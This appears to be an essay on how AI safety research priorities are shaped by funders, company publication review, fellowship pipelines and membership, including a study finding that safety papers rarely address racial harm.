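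Access to models is a weaker explanation. Researchers outside the companies can't inspect the internals of closed models, which should make interpretability harder for them than red-teaming. They can use models with downloadable weights, but David Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best systems. Some company employees, however, say they have little more access than academics. Restricted access probably better explains why few people outside companies study topics such as the control of the most advanced models.

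Funders' preferences could have had a large effect on research priorities, since a few donors with similar views pay for much of the field's training. But these donors may have backed interpretability because good researchers already found it promising. To separate these explanations, someone would have to compare how fast interpretability grew in groups that relied on these donors and in groups that didn't. If it grew equally fast in both, the donors' preferences can't have mattered much.

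Scientific promise also partly explains why researchers stayed in interpretability. The work on Sonnet 4.5 solved a problem that ordinary tests had missed, and the two teams changed course when their evidence and the problems they faced changed. Hendrycks could reply that this took them years. But even if people stayed in interpretability longer than its results justified, it may not have been a poor choice at the start.

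The members' strongest worries don't seem to determine what the field publishes at conferences. Fear of catastrophe brings many people into AI safety, but Silva and Oduro found 28 papers (1.3%) on the control of untrusted models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Some of this work appears elsewhere, and a paper on interpretability may also ultimately be meant to prevent catastrophe. Over the six years they studied, safety papers also shifted from understanding models to attacking and constraining language models. If fellowships were pushing newcomers into interpretability, it wasn't enough to raise the topic's share of conference papers.

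### What companies allow into print

At AI companies, managers and lawyers also help decide what outsiders read. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts and commented mostly on how a result would look. He said researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get approved. A former researcher at the company said claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its dangers.

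A company's publications therefore depend on what it approves as well as what its researchers care about. These accounts come from former employees of one company, and Transformer did not report how many papers the reviewers blocked.

A problem arises when a small group of researchers mostly reads its own work. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues warned in a 2025 paper, quoted by Transformer, that a small set of overlapping authors had written most of the claims about scheming by AI systems. They compared this research with studies from the 1970s in which scientists thought they had taught language to apes. People who already believe that advanced AI is close and dangerous may interpret behaviour as scheming when it has a more ordinary explanation. Summerfield and colleagues wanted research on the danger to continue, but with stricter experiments.

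### Whose harm safety papers discuss

Silva and Oduro found that only eight of 2,182 AI safety papers mentioned race, six of them in passing. None named Black or African-diaspora communities, while 77 of 4,226 ethics papers did. Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, making up 6.4% of that year's total compared with 6.0%.

Part of this difference comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro told their language model to count work on highly capable systems and catastrophic risks as safety, and to put most work on social bias under ethics. They chose this narrow definition because AI companies use it to decide which risks require action. They acknowledge that it guarantees part of the result, so they also recorded the statements about harm in each abstract, regardless of category.

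These extra measures make the lack of attention to race in safety papers harder to dismiss. Only 246 safety papers (11%) mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 3,286 ethics papers (78%). If those 246 had named Black communities as often as the ethics papers that mentioned such harm, about six would have named them. None of the 91 safety papers that tested models for harmful or untrustworthy outputs, a category that explicitly includes bias, gave race substantial attention. At the rate found in ethics papers, about five would have.

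Several papers found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language or training meant to align a model, worked badly for users from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. Yet their abstracts described the harm in the vocabulary of ethics. Only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm in safety terms. More than half of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers in the study.

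Silva and Oduro argue that whether a harm counts as a catastrophe or as bias depends on who suffers it, because the field has a particular kind of person in mind when it speaks of humanity. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white middle-class man as if he stood for everyone. Company policies give some support to Silva and Oduro's argument, since most set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and few mention discrimination. Silva and Oduro found exceptions at NVIDIA and Cohere.

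A division of labour could produce much the same pattern. People who study racial harm may publish where reviewers know the subject, and people who study the internal workings of models may leave racial harm to them. Division of labour is a weaker defence when a safety measure itself causes the harm, because the people who built the measure are best placed to fix it. This explanation would be easier to believe if safety researchers routinely cited and used the ethics work.

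The analysis can't show whether the field's membership caused the gap, because it classified the 2,182 papers by their content, not by who wrote them. It also used only titles and abstracts, so it would miss a paper that discussed race only in its later pages. The labels appear reasonably accurate, since a second language model nearly always agreed about which abstracts named Black communities. Where the two sets of labels differed and the study was wrong, the study had missed a paper. The count of 77 is therefore probably too low.

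The study is a small example of how membership affects research topics. Silva did most of the work during a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics, and she and Oduro asked a question that the field's larger programmes had not. The fellowship may have given her time to pursue an interest she already had, but a programme can change what the field studies, without changing anyone's mind, by recruiting people with neglected interests.

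### Does the field train too many researchers?

Another criticism is that AI safety trains people for research when it needs managers, policy specialists and communicators at least as much. In 2025 the field had more than 20 full-time fellowships, but only about three were for people who didn't want to be researchers, and those accepted at most 2% of applicants. Yet leadership, policy expertise and media work came top when 25 leaders in effective altruism named the skills they most wanted to recruit.

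Critics say the field wastes talent by making people who would be excellent managers prove themselves as researchers first. Suppose 2,000 people apply for 100 research fellowships, and 100 of the applicants would be outstanding managers. If research and management skills are unrelated, about five of those 100 will get a place. If outstanding managers are three times as likely as the average applicant to be good enough at research, about 15 will. The other 85 have to find another way into the field, while organisations promote researchers into management, which may be only their second-best skill.

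Research fellowships may also affect what people aspire to. Newcomers see a clear path into research, with stipends and famous mentors, and may conclude that research is the most useful thing they can do. An employer choosing between a former fellow and a manager from a technology company may take the fellowship as proof of commitment, even though it was an ordinary step in the fellow's research career.

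Some experienced employers would still choose the former fellow. One argued that he could teach a researcher to manage people, but could not give a professional manager enough technical understanding to set priorities. A mathematician who had worked in government agreed. The mathematician had once taught maths to non-technical staff at an effective altruist organisation, and all of them dropped out. This is a good argument for choosing technical people to lead research teams, though not for choosing them for every job.

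Employers are reluctant to take on inexperienced operations trainees because a beginner who mishandles payroll or visas can do an organisation real damage, while a beginner's weak research paper mostly wastes a mentor's time. Nobody seems to know how to teach leadership reliably, so the shortage of leaders doesn't prove that the field has neglected an obvious training programme.

The imbalance has probably shrunk since 2025. MATS's streams on policy and founding organisations partly respond to it, as did the Generator Residency. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a guide for rejected applicants, lists policy placements such as Horizon and TechCongress, and incubators for founders, alongside the most competitive research fellowships. The list shows that more routes exist, but not how many places they offer. If ten policy programmes take five people each and one research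 fellowship takes 120, most newcomers will still train as researchers.

### How priorities affect who feels at home

A field's priorities also influence who wants to join it. Saphra told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of alignment as they would be of someone trying to "recruit you to their religion". Krueger has written that some of the confident claims on LessWrong put off established academics. The site also hosts posts on transhumanism and what Transformer calls techno-eugenics. A Black researcher who finds those posts while looking for work on alignment has an obvious reason to go elsewhere.

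If many such people stay away, the remaining members will find the field's priorities more natural than outsiders do, much as Schneider's attraction-selection-attrition cycle predicts for companies. Rapid growth may interrupt this cycle. Saphra finds that so many students now want to work on safety that academia has no trouble attracting them, and students who arrive through a computer science department may never have read LessWrong.

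A change of priorities can also make existing members feel out of place. Someone who took up interpretability to understand how minds work may have little enthusiasm for investigating a company's latest security incident. Someone who found reverse-engineering remote from any real danger is just as likely to welcome the change. To test whether Google DeepMind's announcement affected who left, researchers could take people who had trained in interpretability before December 2025 and compare their exits over the next two years with those of people from the same fellowships who had trained in other topics.

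People whose subject was never a priority may never join the AI safety community, so there may be no departure to record. For example, a linguist who discovers that a toxicity filter silences speakers of African American English has found a fault in a safety measure. But she will probably publish the finding at an ethics conference, meet her collaborators there and send her students there too.
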